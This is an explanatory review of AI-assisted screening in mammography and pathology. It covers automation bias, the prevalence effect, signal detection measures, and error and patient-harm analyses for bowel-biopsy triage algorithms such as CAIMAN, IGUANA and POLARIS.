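Readers recalled fewer healthy women when they used the AI, although its false marks should have led them to recall more if they were simply following it. In one normal case that AuntMinnie describes, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did with it, even though the software had marked three regions. Its highest score in that case was 35 out of 100, and the low score may have reassured readers.

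The reading order could also explain these results, because everyone read without AI first and with AI second. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and dismissed more false alarms, which is the pattern in both rows of the table. A general reluctance should also have lowered their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software marked, so that figure would help separate the two explanations, but the conference abstract does not report it. A group that read twice without AI would have shown whether the same change occurs without the software.

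The eye tracking suggests only a small change in how readers searched. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them, which was Alberdi and colleagues' second explanation for the CAD results.

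*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limitations that the researchers acknowledge: few normal cases that the software left unmarked, a single vendor, and readers with little experience of working with AI. With more practice, readers might learn where the software is weak, but they might also learn that it is nearly always right, a danger that Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist, raises in an editorial on the study.

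### From the test set to the clinic

In the invented example, the software fails to flag 50 of 1,000 diseased cases, and readers working without it find 35 of them. If automation bias meant they found only 39% of the 50, they would find about 20, and total detections would fall by about 15, from 890 to about 875. Withholding the unflagged cases from readers would lower the total by 35, to 855. To make up for the bias, readers would have to find 91.6% of the flagged disease instead of 90%.

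The 39% from the test is not a reliable estimate of how often radiologists in a clinic find the cancers their software misses, because such misses are much rarer in a clinic. In the test set, the software had missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%, and about one case in four contained a missed cancer. If 0.5% of screened women have cancer and the software misses 5% of those cancers, a radiologist would see one missed cancer in every 4,000 examinations. Radiologists who see the software fail once or twice a year have less reason to distrust it than readers who see it fail every few minutes, so each miss could be more likely to mislead them in practice than in the test.

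The effect on overall sensitivity would still be much smaller, because so few cancers would be exposed to it. A 32-point fall on 35% of cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points, while the same fall on 5% of cancers lowers it by 1.6.

The test cancers may also have been unusually visible. Readers found 71% of them without AI, whereas readers in the 2025 evaluation of Lunit's software found about 37% of the cancers the software failed to locate. At that rate, readers in the invented example would find about 19 of the 50 unflagged cases without AI, and about 10 if automation bias reduced detection by the same proportion. Withholding the unflagged cases would then mean missing 19 that readers would have found on their own, instead of 35.

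Volunteers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answers, and these volunteers read alone. In a screening programme, a second reader who sees the same AI output may be misled in the same way, so double reading protects less against errors caused by wrong AI output than against ordinary lapses.

PRAIM is the best check from routine practice. Its count of 20 cancers was about 44% below the expected 36, close to the 45% relative drop from 71% to 39%. The match is probably a coincidence, given the other possible explanations for the PRAIM gap, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss an effect of this size as limited to the laboratory. PRAIM's software also displayed its result unusually early, before the radiologist opened the examination. According to Eisemann and colleagues, a separate tab in the worklist showed only the normal-tagged examinations, one after another,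 for faster reading.

### Search patterns with accurate AI

When the software is right, the same narrowing of attention can help. In a 2025 experiment led by Jessie Gommers at Radboud University Medical Center, 12 radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms with and without Transpara. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the readers' average area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the software. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds.

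With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured them and high scores prompted a more careful second look.

This result and the British experiment are both consistent with readers who adjust their effort to the software's output, which helps them find cancers the software has marked but makes them more likely to miss those it hasn't. Which effect is larger overall depends on how often the software is right. In the invented example, where the software flags 95% of the disease, readers would need to find only 1.6 points more of the flagged disease to cancel the loss. The gain in Gommers's experiment was 5.5 points across all the cancers. A reader who sees every case might therefore do better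 with good software than without it, even with automation bias. As in PRAIM, withholding alone would not bring this gain.

In an editorial on Gommers's study, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, noted that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it. He pointed out that at one threshold the AI would have flagged every cancer and cleared half of the normal mammograms. He argued that letting clinicians skip a quarter or a third of screening cases would save a lot of time.

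Wolfe's calculation rests on 75 cancers. Finding no misses among 75 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results will usually do worse on new cases. Wolfe is right that the readers would have gained by trusting this software more. But readers who trust it too little lose some of its benefit, whereas if a programme withholds cases from them, they cannot catch the software's mistakes on those cases.

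### Experience and the kind of error

Experience seems to protect radiologists against false marks better than against missing ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the same pattern in nine readers of brain scans. When the software falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of cases rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

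The British readers fit this pattern too. They had a median of 14 years' experience and handled false alarms better with AI than without it, but they also missed a large share of the cancers that the software missed. An experienced reader can examine a false mark and recognise normal tissue, but when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has to decide to keep searching without a prompt.

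The evidence on experience is mixed. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, while in Povyakalo and colleagues' study the most skilled readers' performance fell the most. But these studies give little support to a laboratory that plans to rely on senior staff as its safeguard against missed disease.

### Explanations, timing and training

Developers often propose heatmaps as a safeguard. These colour the areas of an image that most influenced the software's output, so a reader can judge whether those areas are relevant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test in Milan led by Filippo Pesapane. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

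| Wrong recommendations that swayed the reader | AI only | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Shown before the reader decided** | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| **Shown after a first decision** | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the bias, but every reader used them in the last of the three rounds, after seeing the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with the cases or growing doubts about the AI. The effect is also smaller in the adjusted analysis, where the odds ratio for recommendations shown first is 0.56, compared with 0.38 from the raw counts.

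Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to receive suggestions with no explanation, with a heatmap, or with a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Random assignment makes this the better test of whether heatmaps help, but a senior radiologist had drawn these heatmaps by hand, and participants kept them open for only 13% of the examination time. The benefit of heatmaps is therefore unproven. A heatmap can show that a recommendation rests on an irrelevant patch of tissue, but if the software has overlooked a cancer, the map may leave that area blank.

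Showing readers the AI's answer only after they have committed to their own seems more promising and should reduce its influence, but it made little difference in Pesapane's study, where wrong recommendations swayed readers almost as often after a first decision as before one. Similarly, the marks in the CAD studies influenced Alberdi and colleagues' readers even though they were supposed to study the films in the normal way first.

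Pesapane and his colleagues suggest that radiologists first read the images without AI and record their impressions, though their own figures give little reason to expect that this alone would reduce the bias. The record would still be useful, because it would let a department see when a reader had abandoned a correct answer. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, collected such records from ten Romanian radiology residents. When the residents saw the AI output alongside their earlier answers, they changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings, raising it 125 times and lowering it 91 times. Agreement with experts improved modestly, but the study had no group that reread the images without AI, so it's unclear how many of the changes the software caused.

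Warnings have worked no better than explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists one of three videos, covering the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both. None of the videos made a significant difference to errors. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

These experiments left other proposals untested. According to RSNA, Dratsch recommends showing the probability behind each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. However, a cancer that the AI did not mark would have no probability displayed beside it. Gommers's group is studying whether readers should see AI output immediately or only on request. It is also developing ways to predict when the software is uncertain, so that a display could leave out the least reliable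 output.

Taib and colleagues want developers to set thresholds that miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also don't want more marks overall, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But lowering a given algorithm's threshold nearly always adds marks, so developers can meet both demands only by improving the software. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases, because an update to it or the mammography machine could change the software's accuracy without anyone noticing. Testing would not make readers less trusting, but it would show whether the software was still accurate enough to rely on. Unlike heatmaps or warnings, it would also work for cases that no reader opens.

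## Checking how a richer case mix changes the reader

A triage system can change how people read cases even if it never shows them a score or a mark. It removes mostly normal cases, so disease is more common in the rest, and readers behave differently when disease is common.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 cases, 15 of them with disease, and the system clears 500 cases that contain, on average, 0.5 diseased cases. The 500 flagged cases contain the other 14.5, so their prevalence is 2.9%, compared with 1.5% overall and 0.1% among the cleared cases. Prevalence among flagged cases equals the overall prevalence multiplied by the share of diseased cases flagged and divided by the share of all cases flagged (1.5% × 0.967 ÷ 0.5). Clearing half of the cases can at most double the prevalence, while clearing 90% without losing any disease would raise it tenfold, to 15%.

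The prevalence effect is the change in a reader's error rates when disease becomes more or less common in the cases they read. When disease is rare, readers tend to miss a larger share of it and raise fewer false alarms.

### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory explains why the two kinds of error move in opposite directions. The reader judges how suspicious each case looks. Diseased cases look more suspicious on average, but some healthy ones look worse than some diseased ones, so the reader needs a threshold above which to call disease. A reader can move that threshold without getting better or worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones.

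Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas for the two quantities:

ability (d′) = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

threshold (c) = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the reader is guessing. A positive c means the reader leans towards calling cases normal, and a negative c means the opposite. Wolfe (2016) warns in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is not the medical meaning of the word.

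A reader with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0 misses 16% of diseased cases and calls 16% of healthy cases abnormal. If the threshold rises to 0.5, the reader misses 31% of diseased cases and calls 7% of healthy cases abnormal. With 15 diseased cases in 1,000, raising the threshold leads to about two more missed cases and 90 fewer false alarms. With 500 diseased cases in 1,000, it leads to 75 more missed cases and 46 fewer false alarms. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible would therefore raise the threshold when disease is rare. Because a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the best threshold for patients is lower than this rule implies, but rarity still makes readers more likely to call a doubtful case normal.

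The threshold may not account for the whole effect. Readers who rarely find anything may also stop searching sooner, and a lower threshold won't help them catch a lesion they never looked at.

### The same cases at two prevalences

In an experiment that Evans and others reported in 2011, and that Wolfe cites, cytologists in Boston and South Wales judged photographs of cells. Half of the photographs showed an abnormality in one condition, and only 2% or 5% did in the other. When abnormalities were rare, misses rose from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales. The two groups saw different images, so their error rates can't be compared. The cytologists saw only photographs, much as they would see selected fields, so failure to search a whole slide can't explain the extra misses.

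For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening list over nine months. This raised the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

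| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy women recalled** | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in recalls was not. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

Applying the formulas to these percentages gives a threshold of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a shift in the expected direction. But d′ also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8. If only the threshold had moved, and readers had recalled the same 27% of healthy women, they would still have missed about 23% of the cancers. The shift in threshold therefore explains less than half of the improvement. Chance may explain some of the rest, since the clinic result rests on one reading of each of 50 cancers.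 Radiologists may also have searched harder in the laboratory, or worked better without their usual duties.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than prevalence, but they argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not have raised prevalence to 50% in a clinic without the radiologists noticing. Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the errors in screening. The experiment is consistent with that estimate, but it can't separate the effect of prevalence from that of the setting well enough to support a particular share.

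A simulated screening task gives a clearer example of a shifting threshold. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to make cancer seem more common. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from normal images.

### Prevalence and AI support together

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared the original screening decisions on mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years, with new decisions by three radiologists. The radiologists read this rich case mix using the full double-reading procedure, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with Lunit's AI software. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported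 counts.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original screening** | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| **New readers without AI** | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| **New readers with AI** | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| **AI alone** | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Nobody told the new readers how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that the share was high and became readier to recall. That explanation fits the threshold column but not the fall in d′. If the new readers had only lowered the threshold used in the original screening, they could have reached 81% sensitivity with a specificity of about 94%, but their actual specificity was 67%.

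Missing information probably explains much of the drop from 98% to 67%. The original radiologists knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, while the new readers had neither that history nor any previous mammograms. The new readers were also different people, two of the three were authors of the study, and no patient depended on their decisions. The drop is therefore far too large to use as an estimate of the effect of a richer case mix alone.

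AI support raised the readers' threshold again. Across the individual readings, radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times after seeing the software's output and added one only six times. Of the 168 withdrawals, 57 concerned women who had cancer. After consensus, the readers using AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, found 16 that they had missed without it, and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They withdrew suspicions more often when the signs were subtle. The two reader positions withdrew 29% and 17% of suspicions involving distorted tissue, compared with 8% for calcifications.

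The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, where it matched an average radiologist's specificity. Readers who followed it in a set where half the women had cancer were using a threshold meant for a population where cancer is much rarer. A triage programme could create the same conflict by showing marks on flagged cases at a threshold chosen for the full list. The richer mix would make readers more willing to call disease, while a lack of marks would make them less willing. As in the British experiment on wrong AI output, readers always did the reading with AI second, so the order may explain some of the change.

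### Studies that found little or no effect

Some laboratory studies have found that prevalence does not change accuracy, partly because they used a measure that does not depend on where readers set their threshold. Evans and colleagues discuss work by Gur and others in which prevalence did not affect the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in threshold.

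Other researchers kept the images the same and changed only what they told the readers. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses two studies by Reed and others, each with 22 experienced radiologists and 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal one, while those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. Yet Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016) report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that studies of this kind found no difference in accuracy. With only 15 abnormal images in a set, a modest difference would be hard to detect. Lyu and colleagues summarise a similar experiment by Littlefair and others, which found a change in specificity but no significant change in sensitivity.

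Lyu and colleagues' own experiment may be the most relevant to a pathology laboratory. They asked 21 laboratory professionals, mostly medical technologists, to pick out blasts, immature white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% partway through, and nobody told the participants. When they learned after each image whether they were right, their thresholds rose as blasts became rarer. Without that feedback, their thresholds hardly moved, from 0.55 to 0.51 in one group and from 0.37 to 0.31 in the other. Reviewing more than 1,000 blood smears a year did not protect participants from the shift.

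Pathologists seldom get feedback that quickly, and they may never learn that a slide they called normal contained disease. A laboratory that introduces triage without telling its pathologists might therefore see little change in how they read at first. Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants also kept a strict threshold from one block of images throughout the next, where blasts were more common. But in an earlier experiment by Trueblood and others with the same kind of cells, novices and experts shifted their thresholds when the researchers simply told them how common the blasts would be. Pathologists have similar information when they know that software has removed the normal-looking slides.

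### What to expect on flagged cases

The experiments on cytologists and mammography readers compared prevalences of 5% or less with 50%, a much larger change than from 1.5% to 2.9%. For a rough estimate of the smaller change, assume that the threshold moves in proportion to the logarithm of the odds of disease, as an ideal reader's would, and take the size of the shift from the mammography experiment. Starting from that experiment's clinic figures, sensitivity would rise from 70% to 72% and false alarms from 20% to 22%. For the 1,000 cases, the results would be:

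| | Diseased cases found | Healthy people recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader sees all cases** | 10.5 | 197 |
| **Flagged cases only, threshold unchanged** | 10.2 | 97 |
| **Flagged cases only, threshold slightly lower** | 10.5 | 106 |

In this example, the reader calls disease more readily, which catches about as many extra diseased cases as the AI system filters out but also produces nine more false alarms. The gain and loss in detected cases nearly match by coincidence. A laboratory that cleared 90% of its cases could expect a larger shift, to about 78% sensitivity and a 27% false-alarm rate on the cases still read.

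The table probably understates false alarms, because it is based on the assumption that readers would have recalled the cleared healthy cases as often as the remaining healthy ones. Software clears the cases that look most normal, and readers would have recalled few of those. The healthy cases that remain look more like disease, so specificity on the flagged list will fall even if readers keep the same skill and threshold. This fall alone doesn't show that a laboratory's pathologists have become more cautious.

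Total recalls can drop at the same time, since nobody recalls a cleared case. In the mammography triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, recalls fell by 11% while cancer detection stayed about the same (relative rate 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), but in the Córdoba trial recalls rose. To find out whether its readers have changed, a programme should look at recalls per case read as well as per person screened.

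A reader's sensitivity measured on the full list is probably too low for the formula that divides misses between machine and reader. Sensitivity measured on a test set where half the cases are diseased may be too high. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* similarly warns against using its correction rates as estimates for screening programmes.

### Rare disease that still reaches a reader

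If a programme has someone read the low-score cases as a separate list, the prevalence effect makes that reader more likely to miss disease. With disease in 0.1% of those cases, the same rough calculation gives a sensitivity of about 60%, down from 70%. The shift is larger than on the flagged list because prevalence falls fifteenfold among the low-score cases but only doubles among the flagged ones. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also expect radiologists to be less sensitive when they read a low-risk group, although they did not test this.

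A "normal" tag indicates to the reader that disease is unlikely, so it can produce a prevalence effect and automation bias together. Either could explain the shortfall of cancers among PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations.

A particular disease can also stay rare on a flagged list that is rich in disease overall. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), using 10 radiologists and 2,000 lung scan images, half of which contained a lesion. Harmless air pockets appeared in 40% of the images, nodules that can be early cancer in 8%, and cancers in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets but only 1.5% of the cancers, so they evidently gave more weight to the serious lesions. However, the lesions were easy to see and differed in colour, and radiologists might miss a rare disease more often when it is subtle.

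*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and Wolfe reports that most of the remedies his laboratory tried did not work. Brief practice on a target-rich set, with full feedback, did seem to help people who then searched for rare targets, but his group had not tried it in radiology. A laboratory that has pathologists read a sample of cleared slides can avoid part of the problem by mixing those slides, unlabelled, into the ordinary worklist, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms. Pathologists would then apply the same threshold to a cleared slide as to the flagged slides around it.

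## Counting disease in the slides a pathology algorithm would withhold

Most studies of how much disease a pathology algorithm would withhold use archived biopsies of the large bowel, which doctors take during colonoscopy. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies* (Bilal, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of normal biopsies at 30% to 40%. The abnormal ones range from cancer to inflammation so mild that pathologists disagree about whether it is there. A count of missed slides therefore means little unless readers also know what was on them and whether another slide from the same patient showed the disease.

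### From tiles to a slide score

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so most software cuts it into small square tiles. CAIMAN, the algorithm that Bilal and colleagues developed on slides from a Coventry hospital, uses tiles about half a millimetre across and discards any that are less than half tissue. It gives each remaining tile a probability of being normal, of being neoplastic (part of a tumour, benign or malignant) and of being abnormal in some other way, usually inflamed. It then averages each probability across the tiles, weighted by the network's confidence. If the slide's two abnormal scores add up to more than the threshold, the slide goes to a pathologist.

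Averaging tile scores works badly for small lesions. Suppose a slide has 200 tiles, of which two contain cancer and score 0.95, while the other 198 score 0.02. The average is 0.029, so a healthy slide whose tiles all score 0.03 would rank as more suspicious. CAIMAN missed one cancerous slide this way. It detected the abnormal area, but only two tiles were abnormal and the rest of the slide pulled the average down.

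Software could use the highest tile score instead, but a single mistakenly high score would flag the whole slide. If one normal tile in 1,000 gets a high score by mistake, about 18% of normal slides with 200 tiles will contain at least one such tile. Many newer systems learn how much weight to give each tile, a compromise between the two methods.

A pre-screening algorithm can mark a lesion in red on a heat map and still withhold the slide from review. Selected-field reading in cytology largely avoids this kind of miss, because a single recognised abnormal cell triggers a full reading.

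*Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023) tested IGUANA on the same Coventry slides. IGUANA starts from glands instead of tiles. The lining of the bowel consists largely of these tube-shaped pits, and many diseases distort them. IGUANA measures 25 features of each gland, covering its shape, its nuclei and the density of cells around it, and then analyses each gland together with its neighbours. A pathologist can see which gland and which feature made a slide suspicious. The drawback is that some diseases barely change the glands.

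### From slides to a patient

A colonoscopy often produces several biopsies, so one patient may have several slides. In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients and counted 220 abnormal slides that IGUANA had classed as normal. These missed slides made up 4.4% of all slides and 10.4% of abnormal slides, and 7.9% of patients had at least one.

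Laboratories most need a different figure, the share of patients with disease whose abnormal slides were all withheld. It can differ greatly from the rate per slide. If a patient has three abnormal slides and the software withholds each with a probability of 10%, the chance that it withholds at least one is 27%, but the chance that it withholds all three is only 0.1%. These figures assume the errors are unrelated. In practice, inflammation that is faint on one slide is probably faint on the next, so the true chance of withholding all three lies between 0.1% and 10%.

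The same arithmetic also lowers the estimate of time saved. Suppose the software clears 55% of normal slides, and the laboratory opens a patient's whole set if any slide in it is flagged. If a healthy patient has three slides, all three would go unread only 17% of the time, again assuming unrelated errors. Opening the whole set is a good safeguard, but it removes much of the saving that studies report per slide.

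### How many bowel slides the software could clear

Both Coventry algorithms are meant to flag 99% of abnormal slides. Graham and colleagues consider this target reasonable because pathologists often disagree about conditions such as mild inflammation. The two teams also tested their algorithms on slides from two other English hospital trusts and a laboratory in Portugal. They report the results differently, so the columns below don't show which algorithm is better.

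| Source of slides | Slides | IGUANA: share of all slides cleared at 99% sensitivity | IGUANA: at 97% | CAIMAN: share of normal slides cleared at 99% sensitivity | CAIMAN: at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coventry** | 5,054 | 32% | 44% | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| **South Warwickshire** | 257 | 31% | 46% | 44.7% | 75.7% |
| **East Suffolk and North Essex** | 148 | 17% | 30% | 25.9% | 44.8% |
| **Portugal** | 1,131 | 13% | 19% | 56.2% | 71.3% |

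The Portuguese row shows how little a laboratory saves when most of its slides are abnormal, even if the software handles the normal ones well. About 58% of the Coventry slides were normal by the IGUANA team's labels, compared with the third that Graham and colleagues describe as usual, so the Coventry set makes the saving look larger than it would usually be. With a third of slides normal, the same performance would clear about 19% of all the slides. Large-bowel biopsies are about 10% of requests in NHS pathology laboratories, so if every request took the same time, a laboratory would save about 2% of its work.

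The figures for the smaller hospitals are also uncertain. Each cell uses the threshold that gives 99% or 97% sensitivity on that hospital's own slides, which nobody could know in advance. In a set of 148 slides, the 99% threshold depends on the one or two abnormal slides with the lowest scores, and replacing one of them could greatly change the share cleared. Even at Coventry, the share of normal slides that IGUANA cleared at 99% sensitivity averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across three rounds of training and testing. At 97% sensitivity, the standard deviation was only 4 points. In a laboratory with a new scanner or a different stain, a fixed threshold will probably miss more or less than 1% of abnormal slides.

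Inflammation limits how many normal slides CAIMAN can clear. When Bilal and colleagues counted only neoplastic slides as abnormal, the software could clear 83.8% of normal slides while still flagging 99% of the neoplastic ones. When they counted only the other abnormal slides, which mostly showed inflammation, it could clear 47.9% at the same sensitivity. At the threshold for 99% sensitivity overall, CAIMAN missed 6 of the 1,500 neoplastic slides and 16 of the 794 other abnormal slides, or 22 of 2,294 in total.

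At that threshold CAIMAN would have cleared about 1,565 slides, roughly 1 in 70 of which had an abnormal diagnosis on record. PRAIM's radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 of the mammograms that Vara's software tagged as normal. The bowel software is not necessarily worse, because nearly half of all the bowel slides were abnormal and most of those abnormalities were not cancer.

Pathologists had already read and reported every slide in both studies years earlier. The researchers left out some material that a working laboratory would receive, including badly out-of-focus slides and, in the CAIMAN study, slides with fewer than four usable tiles. In routine use, those slides would have to go straight to a pathologist.

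### What the missed slides contained

Evans and colleagues took the unusual step of asking what each of IGUANA's misses would have done to the patient. Two pathologists reviewed the slides, and clinicians went through the patients' records. The 218 slides they could retrieve break down as follows:

| Finding on the missed slide | Slides |
|---|---|
| **Active or chronic inflammation, with or without granulomas** | 106 |
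| **Hyperplastic polyp** | 31 |
| **Microscopic colitis** | 21 |
| **Possible polyp that needed deeper sections to settle** | 16 |
| **Adenoma with low-grade dysplasia** | 13 |
| **Within normal limits, or abnormal in a way that doesn't matter** | 10 |
| **Dysplastic or malignant cells in one fragment, possibly contamination** | 4 |
| **Adenocarcinoma** | 1 |
| **Other** | 16 |

An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Dysplasia is the abnormal appearance of its cells, graded low or high. A hyperplastic polyp carries little risk. Granulomas are small clusters of immune cells.

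Some of the misses result directly from how IGUANA works. It had no features for granulomas, ulcers or spirochaetosis, an infection on the surface of the lining. It left very small fragments of tissue out of its map of the slide, so it never examined one that was dysplastic. In one adenoma it correctly marked a small dysplastic area, but the rest of the slide was normal and IGUANA rated the slide normal overall. The missed cancer consisted mainly of signet ring cells, a rare type that seldom forms glands. Poor scans affected only 6 of the 218 slides. The many missed cases of ordinary inflammation are harder to explain, because IGUANA was supposed to detect them.

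For 129 patients the software had classified every biopsy from the colonoscopy, so the clinicians could judge the effect on the patient as a whole:

| Harm if the software's result had stood | Patients |
|---|---|
| **None** | 114 (88.4%) |
| **Minimal (for example, a delay of under three months)** | 10 (7.8%) |
| **Minor (for example, a delay of over three months)** | 3 (2.3%) |
| **Moderate** | 1 (0.8%) |
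| **Major** | 1 (0.8%) |

Another biopsy most often protected the patient from harm. In 40 instances, it showed the same disease on a slide that IGUANA had flagged. In 39 others, the missed lesion was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed, and the patient needed nothing more. When the clinicians assessed each missed slide as if it were the patient's only one, they judged that 57.1% of the misses would have caused some harm, nearly all minimal or minor. The rate of harm would be closer to that figure in a laboratory whose patients usually have a single biopsy.

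Evans and colleagues conclude that the software may be more suitable for use than its error rate suggests. That is partly fair, but the 88.4% describes only patients who had a missed slide and doesn't reflect how many there were. If the same proportion applied to all 164 of them, about 19 of the 2,080 patients, or 1 in 110, would have come to some harm. One of the 2,080 would have suffered major harm, but because this is a single case, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 370.

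The review also describes software running at a much lower sensitivity than the 99% Graham and colleagues propose, because it missed 10.4% of abnormal slides. Based on the errors that Evans and colleagues report, IGUANA would have cleared about 60% of the Coventry slides at this lower sensitivity, compared with 32% at 99%. About one in seven of the extra slides it cleared would have been abnormal. At 99% sensitivity, it would have missed about 21 abnormal slides, and perhaps two patients would have been harmed if the same proportion of missed slides led to harm. That proportion may change, because the slides still missed at 99% sensitivity could include the strangest-looking cancers.

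Microscopic colitis accounted for only 21 slides but caused 5 of the 15 cases of harm. The bowel usually looks normal through the colonoscope, so the diagnosis depends on the biopsy. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (2024) also identifies its two forms, lymphocytic and collagenous colitis, as weak points for IGUANA. A laboratory could send every biopsy taken for chronic diarrhoea to a pathologist, whatever the software's score, and lose only part of the saving.

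The 16 possible polyps suggest that accuracy figures leave out part of what patients lose when IGUANA clears a doubtful slide. A pathologist who is unsure can cut deeper into the tissue, order a stain, ask a colleague or check what the endoscopist saw. IGUANA can do none of these, so the patient misses those steps as well as the pathologist's first look.

### POLARIS and low-grade adenomas

IGUANA and CAIMAN try to clear only normal slides, but POLARIS is designed to withhold some diseased ones too. *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence* (Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes its development on 15,079 slides from the UK bowel cancer screening programme. POLARIS sorts slides into five classes of increasing risk and recommends no review for the lowest two, which are normal tissue and tubular adenomas with low-grade dysplasia.

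The team set its test plan in advance, then ran POLARIS on 10,842 slides from a hospital in Cheltenham. The software flagged 98.94% of polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer (95% confidence interval 96.92% to 99.78%), which is consistent with about 3 missed out of roughly 280. It cleared 83.04% of the normal tissue and low-grade tubular adenomas.

The 98.94% covers only the most dangerous class. POLARIS is also meant to flag polyps of intermediate risk, such as serrated polyps and tubulovillous adenomas. Julbo and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 86.65%. If this is the usual average of sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity for all polyps that should reach a pathologist was about 90%. The software would then withhold about one in ten of them, nearly all less advanced than high-grade dysplasia. Many would do no harm for years, but POLARIS is meant to send them to a pathologist.

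Zuraw claims in *POLARIS*, a podcast episode about the study, that POLARIS could clear over half of the workload. This is plausible because, with the accuracy above, the software would clear more than half of the slides if normal tissue and low-grade tubular adenomas made up at least 55% of them, and both are common in a screening programme. As with IGUANA, though, clearing half of the slides would not necessarily clear half of the patients.

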